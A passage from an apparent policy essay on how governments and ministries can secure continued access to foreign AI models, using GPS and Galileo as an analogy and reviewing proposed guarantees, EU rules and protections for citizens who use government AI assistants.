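The United States has made a similar promise before about GPS, the satellite navigation system its armed forces run. Until 2000, they deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. President Clinton ended the practice that year, and in 2007 the government committed to building future satellites that couldn't degrade the civilian signal this way. A later president could reverse a policy overnight, but couldn't easily add this capability to satellites already in orbit. The United States kept the ability to deny the signal in a particular region during a conflict.

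Europe built its own system anyway. Galileo began offering services in 2016, and most new phones now use it together with GPS, so drivers may not notice if either system fails. Europeans no longer have to decide how far to trust the American promise, because they would suffer much less harm if the United States broke it.

Access to AI models is harder to protect than access to GPS. The closest equivalent to a GPS satellite built without the feature that degrades its signal is a copy of the model's weights that the provider can't reach, and the US government has security reasons to refuse such copies of the newest models. GPS also broadcasts the same signal to everyone and can't detect who receives it, whereas an AI provider answers each request separately and can refuse a single ministry.

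A European Galileo for AI would also need replacing far more often than the satellite system, because a model can be obsolete within a year, while a navigation satellite is useful for more than a decade. A phone can combine signals from GPS and Galileo, but a ministry has to test a second model before it can rely on it.

Without a technical guarantee, a promise of continued access depends on law and on the consequences of breaking it. Chavez points out that the powers to cut off access are in permanent statutes, while American promises of restraint are often in executive orders. President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI on his first day back in office. Under current rules, officials can also revoke an export licence without notice. Limits on these powers would be much harder to undo if Congress passed them.

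Chavez thinks a public promise is still useful in the meantime. American officials have called their assurance of chips to the United Arab Emirates "ironclad". The assurance isn't law, but breaking it without a good reason would make other buyers doubt American suppliers. He suggests testing firmer terms in the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies led by American firms offer complete packages of AI technology abroad.

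The EU has leverage if a promise of access is broken because ASML is based there, and its untested Anti-Coercion Instrument might let it withhold the company's chipmaking machines. Kenya and El Salvador have no comparable leverage. Chavez's proposed rules would cover only allies and trusted partners, so the countries least able to retaliate might also lack a guarantee.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that small and middle powers negotiate access guarantees, run models at home and keep open-weight models in reserve. This combination is sensible because guarantees make a cut-off less likely, and a tested substitute would limit the damage if access were cut off anyway.

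### What local users would get

Nearly all these arrangements serve the organisation that signs them. Microsoft's commitment might keep a claimant's benefits service online, but the claimant gets no notice of changes and can't enforce the commitment. A trusted-partner scheme would give access to approved countries or companies, and Pax Silica deals with supply chains. Chavez's rule on essential services would help patients and claimants more directly, although only their government could invoke it.

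The EU's cloud law would have the Commission keep a central register of approved services. A citizen who knew which service a ministry used might be able to look up its level, which would show how exposed the service was to a foreign order but not whether it gave correct answers. Irion wants a public consultation before the Commission accepts any associated country, which would give citizens at least a chance to object.

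The EU's model clauses for buying AI help people who want an explanation, but only if the public body includes the clauses in its contract and asks the supplier to comply. European data protection law gives people a right to human review when a machine alone makes a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. This right usually doesn't cover an assistant that only explains the rules, even if its wrong answer leads someone to miss a deadline and lose money.

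Ministries could fix much of this themselves. If a contract gives the ministry a change log and lets it test each update, it should also let the ministry publish the log and the test results. Some providers' terms restrict benchmarking, so the ministry has to negotiate these rights before it signs. A complaint button in the assistant should lead to an official who can correct the answer and report the fault to the provider.

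Users also need a way to reach a person, by telephone or at an office. This costs more than the other measures, and a ministry that bought an assistant to save money will be tempted to cut it. But it helps people who can't use the assistant, and it keeps working if an export order, sanctions or the model's retirement ends access to the model. The ministry should keep enough staff to handle the extra calls on the day that happens.

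Users could enforce some of these terms themselves. English law allows a contract to give rights to people who did not sign it, such as a right to be told when a service changes, but government contracts commonly include a standard clause that excludes such rights.
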